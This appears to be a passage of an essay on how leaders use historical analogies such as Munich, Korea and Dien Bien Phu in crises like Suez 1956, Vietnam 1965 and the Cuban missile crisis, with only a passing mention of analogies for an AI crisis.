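# Historical analogies as decision templates in foreign-policy crises, and the analogies that would frame an AI crisis

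## What does a historical analogy do for a leader in a crisis?

A historical analogy is an inference that because a past event and a present one are alike in some respects, they are likely to be alike in others. The past event is called the source case, and the present one is the target case. Since the 1970s, historians and political scientists have studied how leaders use these analogies, chiefly in decisions about war, because presidents and prime ministers have so often explained a new threat by naming an old one. Much of the argument over how governments should handle an AI crisis now relies on comparisons with nuclear weapons, international inspection and pandemics.

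Munich is probably the source case that Western politicians know best. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and his French counterpart, Édouard Daladier, met Adolf Hitler and the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini in Munich and agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the conference. Chamberlain hoped that the concession would satisfy Hitler. But German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and when Hitler invaded Poland that September, Britain and France declared war. Politicians have drawn the lesson that concessions to an aggressive dictator lead to a larger war, and "appeasement", the name of Chamberlain's policy, has been a term of abuse since.

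In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) reduces analogical reasoning to a formula, AX : BX :: AY : BY. Events A and B share feature X, and A also has feature Y, so B will have Y too. If A is Munich, X is a dictator demanding territory and the democracies giving way, and Y is the general war that followed. A leader who now sees another dictator making demands, and other democracies inclined to yield, infers that a general war will follow here as well. The leader can observe X in both cases, but Y in the present case is still in the future, and it is what he or she most wants to know.

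Two events can be alike in one respect and differ in another, so the outcome of the source case does not guarantee the same outcome in the target case. The inference depends on the premise, which people seldom state, that X produced Y in the source case and that conditions in the target case will let X produce Y again. Psychologists call likeness in visible features surface similarity and likeness in causes structural similarity, and only structural similarity supports the inference. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), an article on the use of Munich against territorial concessions in Ukraine, points to an obvious difference between the cases, which is that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. Someone who invokes Munich over Ukraine is in effect claiming that this difference does not affect the outcome. The claim may be right, but it needs an argument, and people can easily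 miss that when they hear only that "this is another Munich."

### Why a crisis invites the shortcut

In a crisis, leaders must decide quickly while important goals are under threat. They usually know least about what matters most, such as what the adversary intends and how he will react, and they cannot test their options first. Officials who must choose "under enormous time pressures", as the article *History and Policy* puts it, want knowledge they can use at once. A remembered event meets this need because they know how it ended and think they know why.

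Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that policymakers rely more heavily on analogies in crises, and that they take comfort as well as guidance from them. One of his examples is a meeting of the US National Security Council the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the journalist Bob Woodward's account, President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991, which he considered the wrong analogy. He drew on Vietnam instead, and concluded from it that he needed to prepare the public for a long war.

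A historical analogy serves as a decision template when it gives a leader both a diagnosis of the problem and a remedy, which a simple comparison need not do. A prime minister who accepts that he faces another Munich sees an aggressor whom others are about to appease, and concludes that he should refuse the aggressor's demands and fight if necessary. The template saves time because the leader need not search for options once he has settled what the problem is. It is also risky because a wrong diagnosis brings a wrong remedy with it, and the leader may never examine the remedy separately.

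### The six diagnostic tasks

Khong lists six diagnostic tasks that a leader can use an analogy to perform. His larger claim is that leaders do reason with analogies, rather than only using them to justify decisions they have already made. That claim is disputed, but the list is useful either way.

| Task | The leader's question | What the source case offers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | What kind of event is this? | A category and a presumed cause |
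| Assess the stakes | What do we lose if we do nothing? | The losses of last time |
| Prescribe a response | What should we do? | The policy that worked, or the reverse of the one that failed |
| Predict its success | Will it work? | The earlier result |
| Judge its morality | Would it be right? | The verdict of later generations on those who acted or held back |
| Warn of its dangers | What could go wrong? | The earlier mistakes and their price |

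An analogy helps a leader define the situation, judge the stakes and choose a course of action. It also helps the leader predict whether that action will work, judge whether it is right and see its dangers, and these judgements ought to serve as a check on the choice. But a leader who relies on one analogy throughout bases both the choice and the check on the same past event, and so tests a remedy against the evidence that suggested it.

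### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, most of whose shareowners were British or French. He promised them compensation and, according to Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis*, argued that the canal's revenues would help finance a dam at Aswan. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had been foreign secretary from 1935 until February 1938, when he resigned over Chamberlain's approach to Mussolini. Eden's messages to President Dwight Eisenhower contain examples of almost all of Khong's tasks.

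Eden defined the situation by the pattern of the 1930s. In a letter of early September that Mumford quotes, he wrote that Hitler had built up his position through "a series of carefully planned movements" while most people in Western Europe excused him. The seizure of the canal, he wrote, was likewise the "opening gambit in a planned campaign" to expel Western influence from the Arab countries. On this reading, the dispute over a company's property was the least important part of the crisis. Eden did have evidence besides the resemblance. In March, in a *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, he had forwarded a secret report that Egypt planned to create a union of Arab republics by unseating the Iraqi prime minister and overthrowing several monarchies. Eden vouched for the report's authenticity, and Eisenhower called it most interesting, "assuming that the information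 therein contained is completely authentic".

Eden's definition of the crisis shaped what he thought was at stake. Ashton (2016) writes in *60 Years later, Suez Crisis looks a lot like Iraq War* that Eden saw the nationalisation as a threat to national survival, and Dawn's *A tale of two invasions Egypt and Iraq* reports that he warned Eisenhower that Britain had known no situation so hazardous since 1940. It is hard to see how anyone could think this about a change in the ownership of a canal company without supposing that a chain of further conquests would follow.

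Eden argued for acting early. He expected others to reply that it was better to wait until Nasser's intentions were plain, and answered that this argument had prevailed in 1936, when German troops marched unopposed into the demilitarised Rhineland. In late August, Eden (1956) explained in *Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis* that British and French military preparations were continuing.

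Eden was less explicit, and less consistent, about the chance of success. In a letter written soon after the seizure, he told Eisenhower that he had never thought Nasser a Hitler, because Nasser had "no warlike people behind him", but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. Britain could expect to beat an opponent without a warlike people, and such an opponent could hardly put Britain in the danger of 1940. Eden had noticed a real difference between Nasser and Hitler, but he did not lower his estimate of the stakes, and a month later he was writing about Hitler.

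The moral case came from the same decade. Eden openly defended British commercial interests in the canal, as Vessey notes in *Anthony Eden*, but he also took pains to stress that an evil dictator should not get away with aggression. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour opposition leader, also compared Nasser to Hitler.

Eden associated the dangers with delay. In the autumn he wrote in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower* that Nasser was "effectively in Russian hands, just as Mussolini was in Hitler's", and that showing weakness would bring Nasser and the Russians together as it had Mussolini and Hitler. He added that Egyptian plots in Libya, Saudi Arabia and Iraq might be set off at any moment unless Nasser was seen to be losing. The 1930s gave Eden a full account of what might happen if Britain held back, but much less guidance on what might happen if it attacked.

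On 2 September, Eisenhower wrote in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden* that he did not see how force could succeed. He said that American opinion rejected it, that Western Europe's economy could not long bear a prolonged operation and the loss of Near Eastern oil, and that the peoples of the region would unite against the West for a generation or perhaps a century. He also distinguished two tasks, keeping the canal running and preventing Nasser from becoming a menace, which "need not and possibly cannot be solved simultaneously". Under Eden's analogy they were a single task, because if the seizure was the first step in a conquest, then reversing it and stopping Nasser were the same job.

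Eden's letter about Hitler and 1936 came a few days later. In his September reply, which the History Learning Site reproduces, Eisenhower wrote that he did not differ from Eden on Nasser's "intentions and purposes", but he disagreed about the remedy. He expected Arabs to rally to Nasser if the West used force before exhausting peaceful means, and he preferred slower pressure through Arab rivalries, economic measures, a new pipeline to Turkey and more Venezuelan oil for Europe. So a leader can accept much of an analogy's diagnosis and still reject its remedy, but he has to look for other options to do so.

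Israel invaded the Sinai Peninsula on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. The British and French, posing as peacekeepers, began bombing Egypt two days later and landed troops on 5 and 6 November. The Egyptians sank ships to block the canal that the operation was supposed to secure. The United States withheld financial help while Britain was rapidly losing reserves, and Eden's cabinet accepted a ceasefire within a day of the main landing, when British and French troops held about a third of the Canal Zone. The troops left in December. Eden resigned in January 1957, and Nasser stayed in power with a higher standing in the Arab world than before.

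The analogy alone does not explain the failure. Eden had warned Eisenhower against appeasing Nasser as early as March, four months before the seizure, and he had commercial and strategic reasons for wanting the canal back. France had its own quarrel with Nasser, over Algeria. But the analogy plausibly determined how Eden interpreted objections. He was defeated by pressure from his chief ally, which had no parallel in the 1930s, when no friendly power had stood ready to punish Britain for resisting Hitler. Eisenhower had put his opposition in writing weeks in advance, but Eden treated it as the same advice to delay that had been wrong in 1936.

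Eden never gave up the comparison between Nasser and Hitler. In a speech on 17 November, preserved in the New Zealand press archive Papers Past, he said that Britain would never apologise and that the intervention had checked a drift which would have cost countless lives. According to the magazine Time, his memoirs still described Nasser as following Hitler's pattern. No event could have proved him wrong, because the absence of a war is consistent both with successful prevention and with there having been no danger of war. Ian Gilmour (1960), in *Half Circle*, thought Eden's mistake had a precedent in Chamberlain, who had treated Hitler and Mussolini like gentlemen of the years before 1914, much as Eden treated Nasser like Hitler or Mussolini.

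### Which events leaders remember

Gilmour's complaint became a research subject with two books of the 1970s. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May argued that beliefs about what history teaches often influence the makers of foreign policy, who "ordinarily use history badly". According to RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021), May thought their main fault was refighting the last war by drawing simple parallels, mostly with recent events. They seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and do not search further or test its fit. Policy therefore tends to lag behind events. Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* (2010), a summary of the book, describes how Americans between the wars followed a policy of isolation that might have kept them out of the First World War, and after 1945 a policy of containment that might have prevented the Second.

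The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders draw most on events they experienced first-hand, events from early adulthood (which can mark a whole generation), and events with large consequences for themselves or their country, especially the last major war. Any one event influences them more if they know few others. He called analogies a "shortcut to rationality", but he also argued that people learn what happened more readily than why it happened, so they repeat a policy that succeeded and avoid one that failed without asking whether conditions made the difference. Eden, who dealt with the dictators as foreign secretary in his late thirties, fits this account closely. So does Colin Powell, a Vietnam veteran to whom that war "kept flooding back" when he was secretary of state in 2001.

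Munich fits Jervis's list less well, because politicians still cite it though almost none of them are old enough to remember it. Mumford therefore adds events that everyone knows by reputation, often for their infamy. The Strategist observes that few who refer to the agreement know it in detail. That may be part of its appeal, since a story without details has little in it that could fail to match a new crisis.

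In one of May's cases, a decision shaped by an analogy led to a war that became a source of analogies itself. In June 1950 North Korea, a communist state, invaded South Korea. American military planners had earlier judged that the South had little strategic value, but President Harry Truman thought of the unchecked aggressions of the 1930s and sent troops under a United Nations mandate. They drove the invaders back and went on into the North towards the Chinese border. China then entered the war and pushed them south again. An armistice in July 1953 left the frontier close to where it had been. American officials could conclude from the war that intervention saves a threatened ally, or that an army that goes too far north will end up fighting China.

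France had been fighting since 1946 to keep its colonial hold on Indochina against the Viet Minh, Ho Chi Minh's communist-led independence movement. Late in 1953 the French army fortified Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley in north-western Vietnam, hoping to draw the enemy into open battle. The Viet Minh hauled artillery into the surrounding hills, besieged the garrison from March 1954 and captured it on 7 May. Eisenhower had considered air strikes to relieve the French but held back, partly because the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, refused to join in. That July, at Geneva, the French agreed to a partition of Vietnam and began to leave. In 1965, American officials who wanted to fight in Vietnam cited Munich and Korea, and some who opposed fighting cited the French defeat.

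## How did past wars shape the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965?

At the start of 1965 the United States had about 23,000 military advisers in South Vietnam and no ground combat units. The government in Saigon was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom North Vietnam supplied and directed, and there had been repeated coups since generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963. By the end of 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had more than 180,000 troops in the country, and American aircraft were bombing the North.

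Historians often explain the 1965 decisions by containment, the policy of stopping communism from spreading, and by credibility, the fear that allies would stop trusting American promises if Saigon fell. Khong accepts that both help explain why Johnson would not abandon South Vietnam, but he also wants to explain why Johnson fought the way he did. Johnson chose a gradually escalating bombing campaign in February and a gradually escalating ground war in July, rejecting both withdrawal and the much harsher war that some of his generals wanted. A president who cared only about containment or credibility might well have chosen the harsher war, since it seemed to offer a better chance of winning. Khong argues that Johnson chose gradual escalation because he and his advisers were reasoning from Korea.

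### The options

On 27 January 1965, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Johnson that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the current policy was failing (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, 1965). They said Johnson could either use military power to force the communists to change course or negotiate to save what little he could. Bundy and McNamara leaned towards force but wanted staff to study both options. According to the history blog The 60s at 50 (*Wednesday, January 27, 1965*, 2015), the memorandum became known as the "fork in the road" memo, though Bundy did not use that phrase in it.

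Officials had already identified three possible air campaigns against North Vietnam. The United States could continue to raid the North only in reply to particular attacks. It could bomb heavily and continuously from the outset, which officials called the "fast squeeze". Or it could choose the "slow squeeze", starting with limited raids and increasing them gradually to give the government in Hanoi time to reconsider and Washington time to stop. On 7 February the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku while Bundy was visiting South Vietnam. In a memorandum that day, which the historian KC Johnson excerpts in *Vietnam & the Cold War (1965-1968)*, Bundy proposed "sustained reprisal", in which American air and naval forces would strike the North in answer to the Viet Cong's whole campaign of violence rather than to particular attacks. The president chose the slow squeeze. Regular bombing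 began on 2 March, and six days later the first marines landed to guard the airfield at Da Nang.

The bombing did not turn the war in South Vietnam's favour. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the Viet Cong had regained the initiative by the summer and were hurting the South Vietnamese army badly (excerpted in Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*). In June the American commander, General William Westmoreland, asked for enough battalions to bring the American force to about 175,000. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) gave the president three options: withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or expand substantially. Khong counts five options in July, because some officials wanted heavier bombing or a national mobilisation.

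| Decision | Option | Did Johnson choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Air war, February 1965 | Occasional raids in reply to attacks | No |
| Air war, February 1965 | Heavy, continuous bombing at once | No |
| Air war, February 1965 | Bombing that increases by steps | Yes |
| Ground war, July 1965 | Withdraw | No |
| Ground war, July 1965 | Hold at about 75,000 troops | No |
| Ground war, July 1965 | Add about 100,000 troops | Yes |
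| Ground war, July 1965 | Attack the North with the heavy bombers of the Strategic Air Command | No |
| Ground war, July 1965 | Call up the reserves and declare a national emergency | No |

Each of the ground options had an advocate or at least a serious hearing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted to withdraw. Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer whom Johnson trusted, argued for doing as little as possible. McNamara wanted to send the extra troops and call up the reserves, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to call up the reserves and bomb more heavily. On 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising the force from 75,000 to 125,000 at once and would send more as Westmoreland needed them, but he did not call up the reserves.

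### What officials could infer from Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Khong argues that officials could use each of the three source cases to perform all six diagnostic tasks, and that the answers differed.

| Task | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist North is attacking a non-communist South | An aggressor is finding out whether anyone will resist | A Western army is fighting a nationalist movement on its home ground |
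| Assess the stakes | The rest of Asia, and the worth of American promises | A world war | High for the power that stays, bearable for the one that leaves |
| Prescribe a response | Send American forces | Do not give way | Negotiate and leave |
| Predict its success | Good, because South Korea survived | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor, however many troops go |
| Judge its morality | Right, as the defence of a victim | Right to resist, shameful to yield | Doubtful, because the foreign army looks like a colonial one |
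| Warn of its dangers | China may enter the war | Delay makes the later war worse | A long war that divides the public at home |

The Munich analogy gave Johnson a reason to reject withdrawal from Vietnam, but it didn't help him choose how to fight. Anyone who saw Vietnam as another Munich could accept the slow squeeze, the fast squeeze, the deployment of 100,000 troops or the use of heavy bombers, since all of them would resist the aggressor.

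An official who reasoned from Korea got more guidance. Remembering both South Korea's survival and China's entry into that war, he would want enough force to save South Vietnam but not so much that China intervened again. By that reasoning, withdrawal, occasional raids and a 75,000-man holding force were too little to save South Vietnam, while the fast squeeze, the heavy bombers and a national mobilisation ran a greater risk of bringing China in. That left gradual increases in both bombing and ground troops, which Johnson chose. This process of elimination is the core of Khong's explanation, and it depends on two of the six tasks: predicting success and warning of danger.

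The records of July show that the fear of China was real. According to *Notes of Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson and his advisers on 21 July that he did not expect great casualties "unless the Chinese come in". Ball, who opposed Rusk on almost everything else, also warned of Chinese intervention. The next day Johnson asked the Joint Chiefs whether a large American force would bring in China and the Soviet Union. When the army's chief of staff said he did not think so, Johnson replied that MacArthur had not thought so either. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Korea in 1950, had assured Truman that China would stay out. Few remarks in the record support Khong better, because Johnson was using Korea to question military advice in private, with no public to persuade.

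The hopeful half of the Korean analogy also influenced how the United States fought. According to *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011), an article in *American Diplomacy*, the belief that an enemy will break after enough losses came from Korea. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still held this belief in the third year of the full-scale war, though with little enthusiasm. When Clifford pressed him on how long breaking the enemy would take, Wheeler would not give an estimate.

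### George Ball and the French war

Ball had helped to assess the effects of American bombing on Germany in the Second World War, and as a lawyer in the 1950s he had worked closely with the French. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum attacking the assumptions behind American policy, including the analogy with Korea. In Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, and the government in Seoul was stable. South Korean soldiers were ready to fight for their newly independent country, whereas the South Vietnamese had been through twenty years of war. The Korean War had also begun with some 100,000 troops crossing a border, while North Vietnam was slowly infiltrating men into a conflict that much of the world considered a civil war.

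The differences Ball identified between Korea and Vietnam may help explain why South Korea survived. A mandate brings allies, a stable government gives an army something to defend, and an open invasion makes clear who the aggressor is. If these conditions helped to save South Korea, their absence in Vietnam weakens the prediction that American troops would save the South. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a 42-page paper that William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, drafted later that month. Bundy said it contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, but he did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Johnson did not read Ball's memorandum until February 1965, after he had begun bombing the North.

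In the LBJ Library's *George Ball -- Interview II* (1971), Ball said he had argued strongly against troop commitments at a meeting with Johnson on 21 April 1965. In late June he proposed a way out in *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, a paper available from Teaching American History. Johnson would first decide firmly not to send land forces into combat. The United States would then give the factions in Saigon a month to form a civilian-led government of national union, with a programme of land reform and an amnesty for Viet Cong defectors. If they failed, the United States would tell them that it could not maintain even its present level of aid. Ball expected that General Nguyen Cao Ky's military government would then either renounce American help or fall to people willing to negotiate with the Viet Cong. American forces would leave slowly during the talks, and the United States would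 use the time to protect its position in Thailand and Laos.

The French war underlies much of *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1965), dated 1 July. Ball reported that the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had told him that Vietnam was a "rotten country" to fight in and that no great captain had ever been blamed for a successful tactical withdrawal. In the paper, Ball made a similar case without naming France. He argued that no one had shown that a white army of any size could win a guerrilla war in the jungle among people who would not cooperate with it and so gave the enemy better intelligence. He wrote that the war would remain a civil war while the Americans only advised, but once they fought, it would become a war between the United States and a large part of the South Vietnamese population. After heavy casualties, the United States would be unable to stop short of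 complete victory without national humiliation, and Ball thought humiliation was more likely than victory.

Ball thought the decision was urgent because leaving would become harder with every American death and would be easiest before the large units went in. He also asked those who wanted combat troops to carry the burden of proof, because theirs was the course that could not be undone.

### Bundy's memorandum of 30 June

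The day before Ball finished his compromise paper, McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson a memorandum on whether the French experience was a useful analogy. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), available from Digital History, compares the two countries' political position in Vietnam, the military balance, and opinion at home. It is a rare case of an official testing an analogy in writing while a decision was still being made.

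Bundy wrote that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule and had never offered the Vietnamese a non-communist independence, whereas the United States was helping successive Saigon governments at their own request. He also wrote that the French public was never united behind the war. The National Assembly never allowed conscripts to serve in Indochina, and opponents leaked classified reports to the press. As evidence of American support, he cited a Harris poll of 28 June in which 62 per cent approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam, and the vote of 512 to 2 by which Congress had passed the Southeast Asia Resolution the previous August. He also reported that 32 per cent thought the country might be in a land war it could not win. He concluded that the similarities were superficial and that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

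Some of Bundy's argument was sound. Washington was not trying to turn Vietnam into a colony, and the United States was far richer than France, which by 1952 was spending eight per cent of its national budget on the war. But Bundy compared France after seven years of fighting with the United States at the beginning. He listed as an American advantage that neither side had yet fully engaged its power. France had once been in that position too, and the people who raised the analogy were asking where the United States would be after several years of the same war. American opinion in 1965 was weak evidence on that question.

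Bundy's military figures have a similar problem. He put the French side at 470,000 men in the early 1950s and the Viet Minh at 350,000, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. For 1965, he put the American and South Vietnamese side at 320,000 and the Viet Cong at up to 194,000, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The second ratio leaves out North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, which Bundy kept "in the background". If Hanoi committed it, the ratio would fall below that of the French. Bundy also wrote that South Vietnam "would quickly succumb" without American support, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of a people in the middle of their own national revolution.

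Ball's use of the French war had a weakness too. On 21 July he asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid a confrontation, as they had against the French. Wheeler said that was possible, but that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. McNamara added that if they did not fight in large units, the South Vietnamese army could re-secure the countryside. According to Bundy's memorandum, however, the Viet Minh often attacked the French in large formations from 1950, sometimes with as many as 14 battalions, and finally won by a siege. The stronger lesson of the French defeat was that the Viet Minh could choose when to fight, but neither Ball nor Bundy drew it that day.

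### Why Ball lost

Johnson gave Ball a proper hearing. On the morning of 21 July he asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan, and when Ball said he did, Johnson called another session that afternoon to hear his alternative. Ball told him that the United States could not win and could hope at most for a messy conclusion. Ball showed a chart of casualties and public opinion during the Korean War, in which support had settled at about 50 per cent, and warned that mounting losses in Vietnam would bring irresistible pressure to strike harder at the North.

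Ball's case for withdrawal was hard to accept because he admitted that once the Americans left, South Vietnam would come under Hanoi's control. For anyone who accepted the stakes that Korea and Munich suggested, that was the disaster to be avoided. Johnson asked whether other countries would not call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be a worse blow if the mightiest power in the world failed to defeat guerrillas. That was a good answer for someone who expected to fail, but the others in the room did not. Bundy said it was clear that "we are not going to be thrown out", and Ball answered that his fear was of getting bogged down and not winning. Johnson had already told the meeting that he thought it more dangerous to lose now than to risk a greater number of troops.

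The speakers for the majority offered little evidence that troops would succeed. Wheeler put the chance that North Vietnam would send more men at "50-50". The majority defended the plan mainly by describing what would happen if the United States left. Rusk said he did not know where the communist world would stop if it saw that Americans did not keep their commitments. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said the threat of a third world war was greater if the United States stayed out, which he compared to "our indolence at Munich". Ball's colleagues used their historical analogies to judge the stakes, while Ball used his to judge the chance of success. Johnson could therefore believe both that the war would probably be hard and that he had to fight it.

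Americans could also easily dismiss French opinion on the war. In another *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, Bundy reported on a talk with the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville. Bundy thought Couve sincerely believed that the Americans could not avoid defeat, and called this "a comforting conclusion for a Frenchman". An American could take similar comfort in believing that France had lost for reasons peculiar to France.

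Ball's record did not help him. *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), another article in *American Diplomacy*, calls his dissent too little, too late. It argues that he raised no objection at most of the key moments before July 1965, and that he actively helped to enlarge the American commitment in the summers of 1963 and 1964. That judgement gives little weight to his memorandum of October 1964 and his protest of April 1965, but it is fair about the effect of his dissent, since 75,000 Americans were already in Vietnam or on their way by July. Ball had also told Johnson that morning that he would support the decision if it went against him, so Johnson could overrule him without a resignation or a public quarrel. Hardly any senior officials supported Ball. When an interviewer for the LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1969) asked McGeorge Bundy whether Johnson would have had to overrule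 virtually all his advisers to reverse course, Bundy thought the question reasonable for 1965 but not for the two years before.

### How Khong infers a cause

Officials who mentioned Korea may only have been justifying a policy they had already chosen. Khong disputes this using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, and he tabulates how often officials used each analogy.

He first separates public from private uses of analogies. An analogy in a speech may be only rhetoric, but an official who keeps raising it in secret memoranda for years is more likely to be thinking with it. He then asks whether the lessons of the earlier event agree with the option that officials chose and conflict with the options they rejected, a method that political scientists call the congruence procedure. Because agreement could be coincidence, he also traces the process, looking in the records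 for moments when someone used the analogy to reach a judgement or answer an objection. Finally, he compares how well his explanation and its rivals answer the harder question of why Johnson chose one form of escalation over another.

Such counts can show whether officials used the same analogies in private and in public, but not what they used them to argue. In the notes of the 21 July meeting, speakers use Korea as a comparison twice, the French war once and Munich once. Lodge raised Munich in the meeting, and Johnson used it in public a week later when he announced the troop increase, so the private and public arguments matched. But neither use of Korea supported sending troops. Ball used it to predict that public support would fall. Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving South Korea, and Bundy replied that the cases were not analogous because Korea had a settled status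 quo. The better evidence for Khong's argument comes from other documents, such as the exchange about MacArthur the next day.

The record also has gaps. One aide, Jack Valenti, took the notes by hand and had them transcribed later. William Bundy recalled that Johnson met McNamara and Rusk privately between the two sessions, and historians have found no other record of that conversation. Interviews can fill some gaps, but the officials Khong interviewed in the 1980s knew how the war had ended and had had twenty years to revise their memories. Officials can also choose arguments for effect in private. Lodge may have mentioned Munich because he believed the comparison, or because he knew it would be hard to dispute.

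### Rival explanations

Containment and credibility are the oldest alternatives to analogies as explanations of the 1965 decisions. In the July notes Johnson worries about credibility more than about any past war, and one can explain his refusal to withdraw without mentioning Korea. Khong replies that these aims left open what form the intervention would take. This is a good reply, but it narrows his claim, because he concedes that analogies were not needed to explain why the United States fought.

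A simpler explanation is that presidents prefer middle options. Officials who want a particular policy often present it between two extremes, and Johnson, who had spent years as Senate majority leader, was good at choosing what most people could accept. He gave Westmoreland troops, avoided a public mobilisation and let Ball make his case. Khong's evidence that officials seriously considered all the options suggests that the extremes were not included only to make the middle one look reasonable, but Johnson may still have been looking for a compromise.

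Domestic politics is a more serious rival to Khong's account because it also explains the form of the war. In July 1965 Congress was close to passing the laws on health insurance for the elderly and on voting rights that were central to the Great Society, Johnson's programme of social reform. Bator (2008), who had served on Johnson's national security staff, argues in *No Good Choices* that Johnson thought he could lose this programme either by abandoning Saigon, which would turn conservatives in Congress against him, or by openly debating a large war, which would take the money and attention that the laws needed. On this view he chose a war that he could enlarge quietly. His decision not to call up the reserves fits this account very well, since a call-up would have required the public debate he wished to avoid. In the notes of 21 July Johnson asks how to remind people constantly that the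 government was doing things besides bombing.

Vice President Hubert Humphrey drew the opposite political conclusion in a memorandum of February 1965, which Not Even Past reproduces. He advised Johnson that, after the landslide victory of 1964, the president could cut his losses at less political risk than at any other time. He also argued that the public had tired of the Korean War even though it had begun with an open invasion and the United States had fought under the United Nations, and that the administration had neither advantage in Vietnam. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers later said that he gave the memorandum to the president, but there is no definitive evidence that Johnson read it.

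Humphrey's memorandum and Ball's chart create a further problem for Khong, because they show that officials drew different lessons from Korea. Rusk concluded that American force could stop communist aggression in Asia, while Humphrey and Ball concluded that Americans quickly lose patience with a limited war. Many army officers took from it that the United States should never again fight a land war in Asia under tight restrictions, which was one reason the Joint Chiefs wanted more force. If people can argue for withdrawal, gradual escalation and all-out war from the same conflict, then something other than the conflict itself determines which lesson they draw, perhaps their office or their earlier opinions. Ball, for instance, had doubts about bombing before he became interested in Dien Bien Phu.

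Khong's explanation is strongest on the limits that Johnson set on attacks against the North. Fear of China explains this restraint better than domestic politics does. Domestic politics gave Johnson a reason to keep the army's growth quiet, but heavier bombing would not have needed a reserve call-up or much new legislation, and might even have pleased his conservative critics. Any careful president would have had some of that fear even without the Korean War, because China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. But Truman's government had also known in 1950 that China bordered the country it was fighting in, and it had not taken Chinese warnings seriously enough. Johnson's remark about MacArthur suggests that he knew this and meant to avoid the same mistake. The records do not show how cautious he would have been without that example.

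## Do analogies change decisions or only justify them?

Sceptics of Khong's account believe that leaders choose a policy for other reasons, such as ideology, party or interest, and then find a past event to justify it. In a comment on Hemmer's *Which Lessons Matter?*, a study of the Iran hostage crisis and the Iran-Contra affair, the political scientist Ole Holsti describes this as the view that history is a "grab bag from which policy makers select analogies", and calls it unhelpful. Mumford argues that the sceptics' view has become more accurate over time, because politicians since 2001 have increasingly picked analogies to suit their ideology. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and its opponents compared the war to Vietnam.

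Khong's comparison of private with public use is one test of the two views, and timing is another. If analogies help to make the decision, officials should use them while they are still undecided, and some should change their minds as a result. It is hard to trace a change of mind to an analogy, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the analogy. Both views may also be true of the same analogy. Tierney (2007) points out in *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* that an analogy can persuade listeners even when the speaker means it only as rhetoric, so an analogy one official uses to justify a decision may shape another's decision.

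### Pearl Harbor and the missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers, the group that became the Executive Committee or ExComm, debated in secret for nearly a week. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy had secretly taped many of the meetings. Tierney listened to the tapes to learn when each official first mentioned Japan's 1941 surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and which policy he favored before and after mentioning it.

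On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, nearly everyone wanted a surprise air strike. Kennedy said that the United States would "certainly" take out the missiles, and he worried that a warning would give the Soviets time to arm them. That evening Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor frightened him because it would be the beginning of something and not the end. The next morning the CIA's director, John McCone, turned this worry about escalation into a moral objection, writing that the country should not have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". George Ball, the under secretary of state, added in a memorandum that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for Pearl Harbor.

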